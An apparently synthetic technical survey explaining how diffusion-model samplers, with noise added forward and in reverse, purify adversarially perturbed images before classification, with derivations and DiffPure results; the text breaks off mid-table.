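# Noise in the reverse diffusion process as a defence against adversarial perturbations

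## Adversarial perturbations, diffusion models and purification

Adversarial purification defends image classifiers against deliberately altered images. The defender passes each incoming image through a generative model, one that has learned what ordinary images look like, and gives the classifier the cleaned result. Most recent versions use a diffusion model, which produces images by removing random noise in many small steps. Some ways of running the model also add a little fresh noise during those steps. Several defences rely on this added noise, and researchers disagree about how it affects attacks.

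### Perturbations and their size

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker makes to an input so that a classifier mislabels it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described the effect in deep image networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would make a network put a correctly labelled picture in another class. For every network and sample they tried, they found a change that a person could hardly see. In one set of examples, the network labelled every altered photograph an ostrich. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on different data.

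The same experiments showed that random noise harms a classifier much less than a chosen perturbation does. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise (a random number drawn independently for each pixel from a bell curve) to small images of handwritten digits. Its standard deviation was 1, equal to the full range from black to white. The digits became almost unreadable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Perturbations chosen for a particular classifier, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced its accuracy to zero. A chosen perturbation is harmful because of its direction, and a random direction is rarely harmful. Purification depends on this, because it lets a defender add far more noise than the attacker did and still have a recognisable image.

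An attacker with no size limit could simply replace the picture, so every test fixes one. Two measures are standard, both for pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1:

- The largest change to any single pixel value, written ℓ∞. A limit of 8/255 means that no value may move by more than 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. This is the usual limit on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 colour pictures in ten classes. On ImageNet, whose photographs are larger and fall into a thousand classes, 4/255 is more common.
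- The Euclidean length of the whole change, written ℓ2: the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 0.5.

The two limits allow quite different attacks. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a perturbation that uses the full 8/255 everywhere has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the other limit of 0.5. A perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly, changes each value by a little over 2/255. A defence's score under one limit is therefore weak evidence of its score under the other.

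### Diffusion models in outline

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a diffusion model as a forward process that gradually turns data into noise and a reverse process that goes back through the same intermediate stages. The forward process needs no learning, because it only adds Gaussian noise of increasing standard deviation σ until nothing of the image remains visible.

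Reversing the diffusion process requires a trained network. In *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2022), training adds noise n of a known level σ to a clean image y, then adjusts a network D to minimise the average squared distance between D(y + n; σ) and y at every noise level. No network can recover y perfectly, since many clean images could have produced the same noisy one. The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is the average of these clean images, weighted by how probable each is given the noisy image. A well-trained denoiser approximates this average, as *Random Walks with Tweedie* (2024) explains.

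The average also reveals which way the probable images lie. Write p(x; σ) for the probability density of noisy images at level σ. This density is a sum of Gaussian bumps of width σ, one centred on each possible clean image y. At a point x, the gradient of one bump is its height times (y − x)/σ². Adding up the gradients of all the bumps and dividing by p(x; σ) gives the gradient of log p(x; σ), and the result is the weighted average of (y − x)/σ². The weighted average of y is exactly what the optimal denoiser returns, so

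D(x; σ) = x + σ² × ∇ log p(x; σ).

The gradient on the right is the score, which points in the direction in which the log density of noisy images rises fastest. Statisticians call the identity Tweedie's formula, and Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, counts it among the core identities of the subject. A denoiser therefore also provides a score estimate, and papers on purification switch between the two without explanation.

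As a toy example, suppose the data take only two values, −1 and +1, equally often. The optimal denoiser is then tanh(x/σ²). Given a noisy value of 0.8 at σ = 0.5, it returns 0.997, because the original value was almost certainly +1. At σ = 2, 0.8 is only weak evidence for +1, so the denoiser returns 0.20, close to the overall mean of zero. Karras and colleagues show the same effect on CIFAR-10, where the ideal denoiser's output approaches the dataset average as the noise grows. Jumping straight from heavy noise to the denoiser's output would therefore give a blurry image. Samplers, the procedures that generate images, instead move a short way towards that output, lower the noise level, and run the network again.

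Diffusion samplers can be deterministic or stochastic. A deterministic sampler, such as DDIM in its usual setting, follows a path fixed by the starting noise, which is the only source of randomness. A stochastic sampler, such as DDPM, adds fresh Gaussian noise along the way but removes slightly more than it adds. With an exact score and small enough steps, both kinds produce the same distribution of images. Someone who only wants to generate images can choose between them on speed and quality, but a defender has to consider what an attacker can do with each.

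### Purification and adversarial training

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned this machinery into a defence, which they named DiffPure. They start the reverse process from the incoming image plus a moderate amount of noise, where ordinary generation would start from pure noise. The pipeline has three stages:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the image, up to a level the defender has chosen in advance. This is the forward noise.
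2. Run the diffusion model's reverse process from that level down to zero. Any fresh noise that the sampler injects here is reverse noise.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

The diffusion model is trained without adversarial examples and the classifier does not need retraining, so a defender can put the first two stages in front of a classifier that is already in use.

Forward noise makes a clean image x harder to distinguish from its attacked version x + δ. Adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to both gives two Gaussian distributions whose means are ‖δ‖ apart, where ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of the perturbation. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how well two distributions can be told apart, is ‖δ‖²/(2σ²), so doubling the noise cuts it to a quarter. Lu's notes also give the rule that applying the same operation to both distributions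 cannot increase this divergence. With enough forward noise, the denoiser and the classifier must therefore produce nearly the same distribution of outputs, over the random noise, for the clean and attacked images.

Enough noise will also hide the difference between a cat and a dog, even though that difference is much larger than an adversarial perturbation. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this failure, which it calls purification error, with data clustered around −1 and +1. After too much noise, a point from one cluster can follow the reverse process to the other. This limits how much noise a defender can add.

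The older approach, adversarial training, leaves the input alone and changes the classifier. Developers attack the classifier while training it, and train it on the attacked images with their correct labels. Szegedy and colleagues had already tried a version of this, but the method was impractical at first because each training step required an expensive optimisation, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) recounts. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that later work builds on:

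minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ is the classifier's weights, y is the correct label and L is the loss, which grows as the classifier's prediction gets further from y. The attacker solves the inner maximization and the defender solves the outer minimization. Their CIFAR-10 classifier kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they ran, which they considered a record at the time.

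A classifier trained against one kind of attack tends to resist that kind and not much else. Nie and colleagues reproduce earlier measurements of a CIFAR-10 network trained against perturbations limited in how much they change each pixel. It classified 49.0% of images correctly under an attack of this kind with a limit of 8/255, 19.2% under an attack with a Euclidean limit of 1, and 4.8% under one that slightly displaces pixels. Purification involves no training on attacks, so it isn't tailored to a particular kind in this way.

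Purification uses noise to mask the perturbation, which works when the perturbation is small, but a blur or a sticker changes some pixels a great deal. *NAPPure* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested blur, occlusion and distortion on a dataset of traffic signs. Standard purification averaged 43.2% robust accuracy, compared with 33.8% for adversarial training and 70.8% for the paper's own method, which estimates the perturbation along with the clean image. The case for purification is strongest for small additive changes, and nearly all the experiments on reverse noise concern those. Purification also shifts computation from training to use, since every image has to go through the diffusion network many times before it can be classified.

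### How researchers test a defence

Tests of a defence report standard accuracy, the share of unattacked images that the classifier labels correctly with the defence in place, and robust accuracy, the share it still labels correctly under attack. Robust accuracy is meaningful only when reported with the attack used and the limit on perturbation size. It is an upper bound on accuracy under the strongest possible attack within that limit, because a better attack might find harmful perturbations that the tested one missed.

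This has been a persistent problem in the field. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven seemed strong because they gave attacks misleading gradients. With better attacks, they defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially. As is usual in this literature, they assumed an attacker who knows the classifier and the defence in full, including the distribution of any random numbers the defence uses, but not the particular numbers it will draw.

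The basic attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, changes each value slightly in the direction that raises the loss, brings the total change back within the size limit, and repeats.

Each run of a randomised defence gives a different gradient, so attacking it requires an extra step. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many draws of the defence's noise, so that the attacker optimises against the defence's typical behaviour. Nie and colleagues used 20 draws.

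Other defences have no usable gradient, or one that takes too much memory to compute through a long chain of denoising steps. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs such a defence normally in the forward direction and substitutes a simpler function when computing the gradient. A purifier's output resembles its input, so the attacker can treat purification as the identity function in the backward pass. Because the resulting gradient is only approximate, withstanding BPDA is weaker evidence of robustness than withstanding an attack that uses exact gradients. In Nie and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, DiffPure scored about eleven points higher against BPDA with EOT than against the stronger suite described next.

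AutoAttack, introduced by Croce and Hein (2020) in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, is a suite of four attacks that requires no tuning. It combines two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, another gradient-based attack, and one that uses no gradients. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for nearly all of them. For 13 models, the difference was more than ten percentage points. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, which leaves room for additional attacks designed against a particular defence.

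Purification with a stochastic sampler confronts an attacker with two sets of random numbers, one from the forward process and one from the reverse. The forward noise alone already makes the defence random. It also blurs the distinction between a clean image and an attacked one, but only on average. For any single draw of the forward noise, the two noised images still differ by exactly δ, and the denoising has to shrink that difference if the perturbation is to disappear. Nguyen and colleagues say that extra noise in the reverse process dilutes the perturbation. The reverse noise may equally leave the difference much as it was and only add random numbers that the attacker cannot predict, in which case an EOT attack would struggle just the same. What does the reverse noise contribute beyond the forward noise?

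## How noise enters the reverse process and what it does to a perturbation

The designers of diffusion samplers added noise to the reverse process to improve image quality, not to defend against attacks. The samplers' equations also determine what happens to a perturbation, and for simple data this can be calculated exactly. The added noise affects the perturbation only indirectly. The sampler has to denoise more to remove this noise, and the extra denoising also shrinks the perturbation.

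### The DDPM step

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, introduced the sampler known as DDPM. Its forward process has 1,000 steps. Step i multiplies the image by √(1 − βᵢ) and adds Gaussian noise of variance βᵢ, which rises from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last. After i steps a clean image x₀ has become

xᵢ = √ᾱᵢ × x₀ + √(1 − ᾱᵢ) × ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise of variance 1 and ᾱᵢ is the product of all the factors (1 − β) so far. A network ε̂ learns to estimate ε from xᵢ. This is the denoiser in another form, since subtracting the estimated noise leaves an estimate of the clean image. The sampler then works backwards, one step at a time:

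xᵢ₋₁ = [ xᵢ − βᵢ/√(1 − ᾱᵢ) × ε̂(xᵢ) ] / √(1 − βᵢ) + τᵢ z.

The last term is the reverse noise, where z is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise and τᵢ sets its size. The sampler omits this term from the final step so that the finished image has no freshly added noise.

Many slightly cleaner images could have led to the same xᵢ, and everything before the last term estimates their average. If the sampler returned that average each time, its images would vary too little, so the reverse noise restores the missing variation. Ho and colleagues considered two variances for this noise. The larger, τᵢ² = βᵢ, is optimal if the data are Gaussian noise with variance 1. The smaller, τᵢ² = βᵢ(1 − ᾱᵢ₋₁)/(1 − ᾱᵢ), is optimal if the data consist of a single image. Real image data lie between these extremes.

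### DDIM and the parameter η

A thousand network evaluations per image is slow, and Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, looked for a shorter route. They noticed that the training objective depends only on how the noisy image at each level relates to the clean one. It does not depend on how the levels relate to each other, so many different samplers can use the same trained network. Their general update has three parts:

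xᵢ₋₁ = √ᾱᵢ₋₁ × x̂₀ + √(1 − ᾱᵢ₋₁ − τᵢ²) × ε̂(xᵢ) + τᵢ z.

Here x̂₀ is the predicted clean image. The middle term puts back some of the noise that the network estimated in xᵢ, and the last term adds new noise. The variances of these two terms sum to 1 − ᾱᵢ₋₁, the right amount for the next noise level, so the designer can split it between old and new noise in any proportion. The parameter η sets the split by making τᵢ equal to η times the smaller DDPM value. Setting η = 1 gives DDPM, and η = 0 gives the deterministic sampler DDIM.

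The contrast is easier to see after dividing each noisy image by √ᾱ, which turns it into the clean image plus noise of standard deviation σ. Write D for the denoiser's output at x, so that x − D is the estimated noise. Moving from level σ to a lower level σ′ then takes the following form:

- DDIM: x′ = D + (σ′/σ) × (x − D)
- DDPM: x′ = D + (σ′/σ)² × (x − D) + σ′ √(1 − σ′²/σ²) × z

If the noise level falls from 1 to 0.5 in one step, DDIM keeps half of the estimated noise. DDPM keeps a quarter and adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.43, which brings the total to 0.5. If the network's noise estimate includes part of a perturbation, DDPM removes three quarters of that part and DDIM removes half.

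### The stochastic equation and the probability flow

As the steps become smaller and more numerous, both samplers approach differential equations. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, derived a stochastic equation that reverses the forward process, using a result that the mathematician Brian Anderson published in 1982. They also derived a noise-free companion, which they called the probability flow. In the notation of Xu, Deng and colleagues' *Restart Sampling for Improving Generative Processes* (2023), where the noise level t itself serves as the clock, the two equations are:

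- Stochastic: dx = −2t ∇ log p(x; t) dt + √(2t) dw
- Noise-free: dx = −t ∇ log p(x; t) dt

The level t decreases to zero, so dt is negative and both equations move x towards higher density. The term dw is fresh Gaussian noise at every instant. DDPM solves a version of the stochastic equation in finite steps, and DDIM does the same for the noise-free one.

The score term is twice as large in the stochastic reverse equation as in the deterministic one. *Differentially Private Diffusion Models* (2022) gives finite-step versions of both. In these, a deterministic step from noise level 1 to 0.9 moves the image a tenth of the way to the denoiser's output, while a stochastic step moves it a fifth of the way and then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.45. The stochastic step removes about twice as much noise variance as the schedule requires and adds half of that back.

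Karras and colleagues showed that the factor of two is only one option. They split the stochastic equation into the probability flow, a term that removes noise by moving the sample further along the score, and a term that adds new noise. A rate β(t) controls the last two terms and sets how quickly new noise replaces old. With β(t) = 0 only the probability flow remains, and β(t) = 1/t gives the standard stochastic equation. They found no special merit in that value and recommended choosing the amount of noise by experiment.

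### Churn

Their own stochastic sampler, which they describe as adding "churn", separates the injection of noise from its removal. At each step it does two things:

1. It raises the noise level from t to (1 + γ)t by adding Gaussian noise of just the variance needed.
2. It runs the denoiser at this higher level and follows the noise-free equation down to the next level on the schedule.

The factor γ equals a setting called S_churn divided by the number of steps, capped at √2 − 1 (about 0.41). At the cap, the new noise has the same variance as the noise already in the image. With S_churn at 40 and 200 steps, γ is 0.2, so a step that starts at noise level 1 adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.66 to reach level 1.2. A conventional solver for stochastic equations would run the network on the image as it was before the noise was added, and Karras and colleagues found that this difference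 from their sampler matters when steps are large.

They also found that too much churn, the adding and removing of noise, gradually erased detail on every dataset and with every network they tried. Colours also became oversaturated at very low and very high noise levels. An exact denoiser, computed by formula, caused no such damage. They suspected that trained networks remove slightly too much noise at each pass. To counter this, they used churn only over a middle range of noise levels and made the added noise slightly stronger than the theory requires. NADD, a purification defence by Nguyen and colleagues, uses its own version of churn.

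### Why the samplers agree on the distribution

With an exact score, all these samplers produce the same distribution of noisy images at every noise level. Churn, for example, first adds independent Gaussian noise to x. If x was a clean image plus noise of level t, it is now a clean image plus noise of a higher level, which matches the model's training distribution at that level. The noise-free equation then maps this distribution to the correct one at a lower level, apart from the error of taking a finite step.

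In the stochastic equation, random noise spreads the images out while the extra score term pulls them towards denser regions. At the correct distribution, these two effects cancel exactly, whatever the rate β, so a designer can change β without retraining the model.

These guarantees apply to the distribution as a whole and constrain individual paths little. DDPM can return widely different images from the same starting noise. The guarantees also assume that the sampler starts from the correct distribution. An attacked image with forward noise added lies slightly off that distribution, and the samplers behave differently when they start there.

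### Reverse noise as error correction

Samplers make errors even without an attacker, because the network's score estimate is imperfect and each finite step adds more error. According to Karras and colleagues, reverse noise helps because the added noise and the extra score term keep driving the images towards the correct distribution for the current noise level, regardless of errors made at earlier levels.

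The evidence comes mostly from the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they match better. Song and colleagues sampled CIFAR-10 images in 1,000 steps from two kinds of model. For one kind, a stochastic sampler scored 4.79 and the probability flow 15.41. For the other the gap was small, 3.21 against 3.59. The tests by Song, Meng and Ermon, also on CIFAR-10, show how much the result depends on the number of steps:

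| Reverse noise | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (η = 0, DDIM) | 13.36 | 4.16 | 4.04 |
| Smaller DDPM noise (η = 1) | 41.07 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Larger DDPM noise | 367.43 | 9.99 | 3.17 |

The noisiest sampler is the best of the three with 1,000 steps and useless with ten. Xu and colleagues explain this with upper bounds on the distance between the generated and true distributions. In their bound for the noise-free equation, earlier errors carry forward at full size. In the bound for the stochastic equation, earlier errors are multiplied by a factor below one, but new errors shrink only with the square root of the step size, rather than in proportion to it as they do for the noise-free equation. Noise therefore helps only when the run has enough steps. *Adaptive Stochastic Coefficients for Accelerating Diffusion Sampling* (2025) starts from similar bounds and tries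 to reduce earlier errors in fewer steps by controlling how much noise each step adds.

Xu and colleagues' own sampler, Restart, adds a large amount of noise all at once, denoises with the noise-free equation, and repeats the cycle several times. On CIFAR-10 it matched the FID of the best earlier stochastic sampler in a tenth of the steps. However, in CIFAR-10 tests of a related kind of model that works on discrete values, *On the Error-Correcting Effects of Stochasticity in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) found that quality usually improved over the first few restarts and then declined, as errors from the repeated denoising accumulated.

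Reverse noise helps only when there are errors for it to correct. After Karras and colleagues improved the training of their CIFAR-10 model, any amount of reverse noise made its images worse. On the more varied ImageNet, at 64×64 pixels, some noise still helped, but less than before.

The proof for Restart gives a reason to be cautious about treating a perturbation as one more error for the sampler to correct. It compares a path that starts from the correct distribution with one that starts from the wrong distribution, and chooses the random noise on each so that the two land on the same point as often as possible. Once they meet, they stay together. If the difference between two images is as long as the noise's standard deviation, the best possible chance that they meet after one addition of noise is 62%. At ten standard deviations, it is less than one in a million. The paths can meet only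 if they receive different noise, because identical noise would leave the difference between them unchanged.

### An offset in one dimension

To see what happens to the difference when the noise is the same, suppose each data point is a single number drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. At noise level u, the noisy data have variance s² + u², so the exact score is −x/(s² + u²).

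Now run the sampler from x and from x + e, using the same noise values for both. Here e is the offset that the attacker caused. Subtracting one path from the other cancels the noise and leaves an equation for the offset alone:

- Noise-free: de/du = u e / (s² + u²)
- Stochastic: de/du = 2u e / (s² + u²)

In the noise-free case the solution is proportional to √(s² + u²), and in the stochastic case to s² + u². Running the level down from t to 0 therefore multiplies the offset by

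- s / √(s² + t²) under the noise-free equation,
- s² / (s² + t²) under the stochastic equation.

With s = t = 1, the factors are 0.71 and 0.50. Pierret and Galerne (2024), in *Diffusion models for Gaussian distributions*, give the exact solutions of both equations for Gaussian data in any number of dimensions. The noise-free solution multiplies the input by a ratio of standard deviations, while the stochastic solution multiplies it by a ratio of variances and adds noise that does not depend on the input. After a change of scale, these ratios are the two factors above.

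The stochastic factor is the square of the noise-free factor because the score term is twice as large. If noise is injected at k times the standard rate and the score term is increased to match, the factor becomes the noise-free factor raised to the power 1 + k. At three times the standard rate, the factor is 0.25 when s = t = 1, and an exact sampler would still produce the correct distribution.

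Churn shows most clearly that the offset shrinks as the noise level comes down. Adding noise to go from level 1 to level 1.2 leaves the offset unchanged. Returning to level 1 with the noise-free equation multiplies it by √(2/2.44), or 0.91, so each round trip removes 9% of the offset.

For these data, DDPM multiplies an offset by exactly 0.50 however many steps the sampler takes, but the factor for DDIM depends on the number of steps. It approaches 0.71 only when the steps are small. A single DDIM step from level 1 to 0 returns the denoiser's output, so the factor is also 0.50, and two steps, passing through level 0.5, give 0.60. Comparing the two samplers at very low step counts will therefore understate the effect of reverse noise on an offset.

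Holding the noise fixed is the right calculation if the attacker knows every draw; otherwise the attacker can work only with the distribution of outputs. With s = t = 1 again, suppose a clean input and its attacked version are δ apart. After forward noise of standard deviation 1, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their distributions is δ²/2. The noise-free equation multiplies both the distance between the means and the standard deviation by 0.71, so the divergence remains δ²/2. The stochastic equation halves the distance, but its fresh noise keeps the standard deviation at 0.87, so the divergence falls to δ²/6.

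Nie, Guo and colleagues (2023), a different group from the one behind DiffPure, prove a general version of this contrast in *The Blessing of Randomness*. They study image editing, where a user's change moves a noisy image off the distribution that the model expects. With an exact score and any data distribution, the divergence caused by this mismatch decreases under the stochastic equation and stays constant under the noise-free one.

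In the example, reverse noise reduces the offset from 0.71δ to 0.50δ, even if the attacker knows all the noise. It also adds random spread, which hides the remaining offset only from someone who does not know the noise.

### Wide directions and genuine detail

A Gaussian distribution in many dimensions behaves like a set of separate one-dimensional problems. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models* (2024) solves the noise-free equation this way, with one solution along each principal direction of the data. Each direction has its own s, and the shrinkage depends only on how s compares with the noise level t:

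| s divided by t | Noise-free | Stochastic | Stochastic, triple noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

Almost any sampler removes an offset along directions in which the data hardly vary, but the offset survives almost whole along directions in which they vary widely, and even tripling the reverse noise makes little difference there. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, reach the same conclusion from a slightly different Gaussian calculation. They cite estimates that natural images vary mainly along a few dozen dimensions, about 30 for CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

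If 30 of the 3,072 directions in such an image are wide, a random perturbation has only about 1% of its squared length in them, and purification should remove nearly all the rest. But attackers do not choose perturbations at random, and one who knows about the purifier can search the wide directions, although they contain far fewer perturbations to choose from.

The formula also applies to differences that aren't adversarial, so if two clean images differ by e, purification brings them closer by the same factor. With s = t = 1, only a quarter of the variance in the stochastic sampler's output comes from the input, while another quarter comes from the forward noise and half from the reverse noise. For the noise-free sampler, half comes from the input and half from the forward noise. Both outputs have the correct total variance and so look like genuine data, but less of the stochastic output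 depends on the input image. If the classifier relied on the lost detail, the reverse noise has removed evidence for the correct label along with the perturbation.

### How far the Gaussian case carries over

These formulas are an illustration, because real images do not follow a Gaussian distribution and a trained network's score is not exact. Still, *The Hidden Linear Structure in Score-Based Models and its Application* (2023) found that the Gaussian solution largely describes how trained models sample, at least qualitatively. That solution also explains why changes have a greater effect along directions in which images vary widely.

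Liu and Wei followed random perturbations through trained models. The perturbations shrank quickly at first, then more slowly once most of what remained lay along wide directions. This matches the Gaussian pattern, but the pace differed systematically from the Gaussian prediction. The measured compression rates were lower for DDPM than for DDIM, as the formula predicts, but by much less than squaring would give.

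The Gaussian picture fails most clearly between clusters. An offset shrinks wherever the denoiser's output changes more slowly than its input, which for Gaussian data is everywhere. In the earlier example, where the data take only the values −1 and +1, the denoiser is tanh(x/σ²). Halfway between the two values, at noise level 0.5, its output changes four times as fast as its input, so an offset there grows, and the doubled score term of the stochastic equation makes it grow twice as fast. A perturbation just large enough to carry the noisy point past the middle can grow to the full distance between the clusters. Fresh noise can also carry the point back, so the final label depends on the noise as well as on the attack.

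## DiffPure: noise on the way in and on the way back

DiffPure adds noise to an image once before the reverse process and again at every step of it. Nie and colleagues supported the forward noise with a proof and the reverse noise with an experiment. The proof is sound, but it establishes less than the claim that noise washes out a perturbation. The experiment showed a large benefit from reverse noise, but stronger attacks later removed most of it.

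### Earlier purifiers and two parallel ones

Random purification is older than diffusion-based defences. *Stochastic Security* (Hill, Mitchell and Zhu, 2020) used an energy-based model, a network that gives each image a number, called its energy, that is low for images like those in the training data. The purifier uses Langevin dynamics, taking many small steps towards lower energy and adding fresh Gaussian noise at each one. On CIFAR-10, the defence had 84.12% standard accuracy and 54.90% robust accuracy against BPDA with EOT.

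In 2021 Yoon, Hwang and Lee replaced the energy model with a score network. Their method, ADP, adds Gaussian noise only at the start, then takes up to eight steps along the estimated score. Its robust accuracy was 70.01% against the same kind of attack. With so few steps, an attacker can compute exact gradients through the whole purifier. Lee and Kim did this in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) and cut ADP's robust accuracy to 33.48%.

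Two other groups developed diffusion purifiers at about the same time as DiffPure. In *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) proposed GDMP, which purifies each image several times with a DDPM. They reasoned that the forward noise should be large enough to "submerge" the perturbation, so that the reverse process removes both. A guidance term pulls the image at each reverse step towards a noised copy of the input to preserve its content. GDMP scored 90.10% when the attacker ignored the purifier and 79.57% against BPDA with EOT.

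Guidance carries an obvious danger, since the input contains the perturbation. Wang and colleagues therefore made it weaker at low noise levels, where the noise no longer covers the perturbation. Lee and Kim found that this was not enough. They attacked GDMP with gradients computed through a shortened version of the purifier:

| Guidance in GDMP | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
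| None | 87.70% | 38.44% |
| Mean squared error | 89.96% | 24.06% |
| Structural similarity | 93.75% | 6.88% |

When the purifier kept more of the input, it did better on clean images but worse under attack. The Gaussian calculation in the previous section has the same trade-off.

Blau, Ganz and colleagues (2022) present the other parallel defence in *Threat Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defense using Diffusion Models*. They make the dilution argument explicitly, writing that the injected noise is much larger than the perturbation and so "overshadows" it. They also credit the noise added at every step, and contrast their method with ADP on this point. Against an attacker with full knowledge of the defence, their purifier kept 63.40% accuracy and ADP kept 31.42%. The two methods use different networks and procedures, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reverse noise. In a separate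 test with attacks that averaged over the noise, their purifier kept 51.05% accuracy.

### What the two theorems establish

DiffPure measures the amount of forward noise by a time t*, which runs from 0 for the untouched image to 1 for pure noise. For CIFAR-10, t* is usually 0.1, equivalent to the first 100 of DDPM's 1,000 forward steps.

The first theorem of Nie and colleagues concerns two distributions: p, the distribution of clean images, and q, that of attacked ones. Both receive the same forward noise. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them then changes at the rate

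d KL(p‖q)/dt = −½ β(t) × F(p, q),

where β(t) is the rate at which the process adds noise and F is the average squared distance between the scores of the two distributions. F is zero only when the distributions are identical, so the divergence falls until nothing distinguishes them.

The theorem does not take labels into account. Suppose an attack could turn every cat picture into an existing dog picture and every dog picture into an existing cat picture. The clean and attacked distributions would be identical, with a divergence of zero, and the classifier would be wrong every time. The size limit rules out such an attack, but the example shows that closeness between two populations of images does not guarantee the right answer for any one image. The theorem also covers only the forward noise, which is the same for every sampler. It therefore cannot fully explain why one sampler should resist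 attacks better than another, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*.

The second theorem limits how far the purified image x̂ can end up from the clean image x. With high probability,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + C₁ √(e^(2γ) − 1) + C₂ γ.

Here γ is half the integral of β(t) from 0 to t*. C₁ is slightly more than √(2d) for an image with d pixel values, and C₂ is twice the maximum length of the score network's output. The second term comes from the forward and reverse noise, and the third from the movement along the score.

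Both of these terms grow with t*, so the bound is lowest at t* = 0, where there is no purification and the perturbation is intact. The bound never falls below ‖δ‖, so it limits the damage purification can do but does not show that purification removes any of the perturbation. It is also loose. With the usual noise schedule and pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, the largest perturbation allowed on CIFAR-10 under the 8/255 limit has a length of 3.5, while the noise term alone is at least 26.7 at t* = 0.1. The proof adds the noise and the score movement as if they were unrelated, although the score movement removes the noise.

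Together the theorems describe a trade-off, which also appeared in the experiments of Nie and colleagues. Standard accuracy fell steadily as t* increased, while robust accuracy first rose and then fell. The best t* was between 0.075 and 0.1 for the two standard limits on perturbation size on CIFAR-10, and 0.15 for an attack that slightly displaces pixels. Neither theorem gives these values, so a defender has to find the best t* by testing, and the result depends on the attack used.

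### Noise in one pixel and noise along the pattern

At t* = 0.1 the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel is more than five times the size of the perturbation, which fits the words "submerge" and "overshadow". The forward process multiplies the image by 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32 to each pixel value. A perturbation at the 8/255 limit changes each value by 0.063 on this scale, or 0.059 after the multiplication.

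But a perturbation is a pattern across 3,072 values, and a network can respond to all of them together. We can measure how much of the pattern is present by multiplying each value of the noisy image by the corresponding value of the pattern, adding the products and dividing by the pattern's Euclidean length. The perturbation's contributions all have the same sign and add up to 0.059 × √3,072, or 3.3. The noise's contributions are positive and negative and largely cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of only 0.32, the same as in one pixel. The perturbation therefore shifts the measurement by about ten standard deviations of the noise.

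Someone who knew the clean image and the pattern could tell from the noisy image whether the perturbation was there, with about one error in six million tries. To reduce the perturbation to one standard deviation of the noise, the defender would need t* of about 0.5. The image would then have 28% of its original contrast, under noise with a standard deviation of 0.96. Lee and Kim found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell beyond t* = 0.2.

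Reverse noise does not change this much. With the 100 reverse steps that DiffPure uses at this setting, the noise injected at each step has a standard deviation between 0.01 and 0.046, which is smaller than the perturbation even in a single pixel. Over all the steps, this noise adds up to about as much as the forward noise. If all the noise from both directions stayed in the image and the score network removed nothing, the perturbation's length would still be about seven times the standard deviation of the combined noise.

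The length of a perturbation relative to the noise depends on the size limit and the number of pixels in the image. Under the Euclidean limit of 0.5, with DiffPure's setting of t* = 0.075, the perturbation is only about four standard deviations long. For a fixed limit per pixel, an image with four times as many pixels allows a perturbation twice as long, while the noise along any one direction stays the same. At the ImageNet limit of 4/255 and t* = 0.15, a full-size perturbation of a 224×224 photograph is more than twenty standard deviations long under the same noise schedule.

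If the perturbation disappears, it is because the denoiser rebuilds the image without following the perturbation's pattern, not because the noise outweighs that pattern.

### The first comparison of samplers

Nie and colleagues tested the contribution of reverse noise directly. They kept the diffusion model and the classifier the same and compared three ways of cleaning the image. One version solved the stochastic reverse equation, and another solved the noise-free probability flow, both after forward noise at t* = 0.1. The third had no forward noise and ran Langevin dynamics instead, which injects noise but consults the score network only at its lowest noise level. They tuned its settings by a search and attacked all three with AutoAttack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

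| Sampling method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic equation (DiffPure) | 89.02% | 70.64% |
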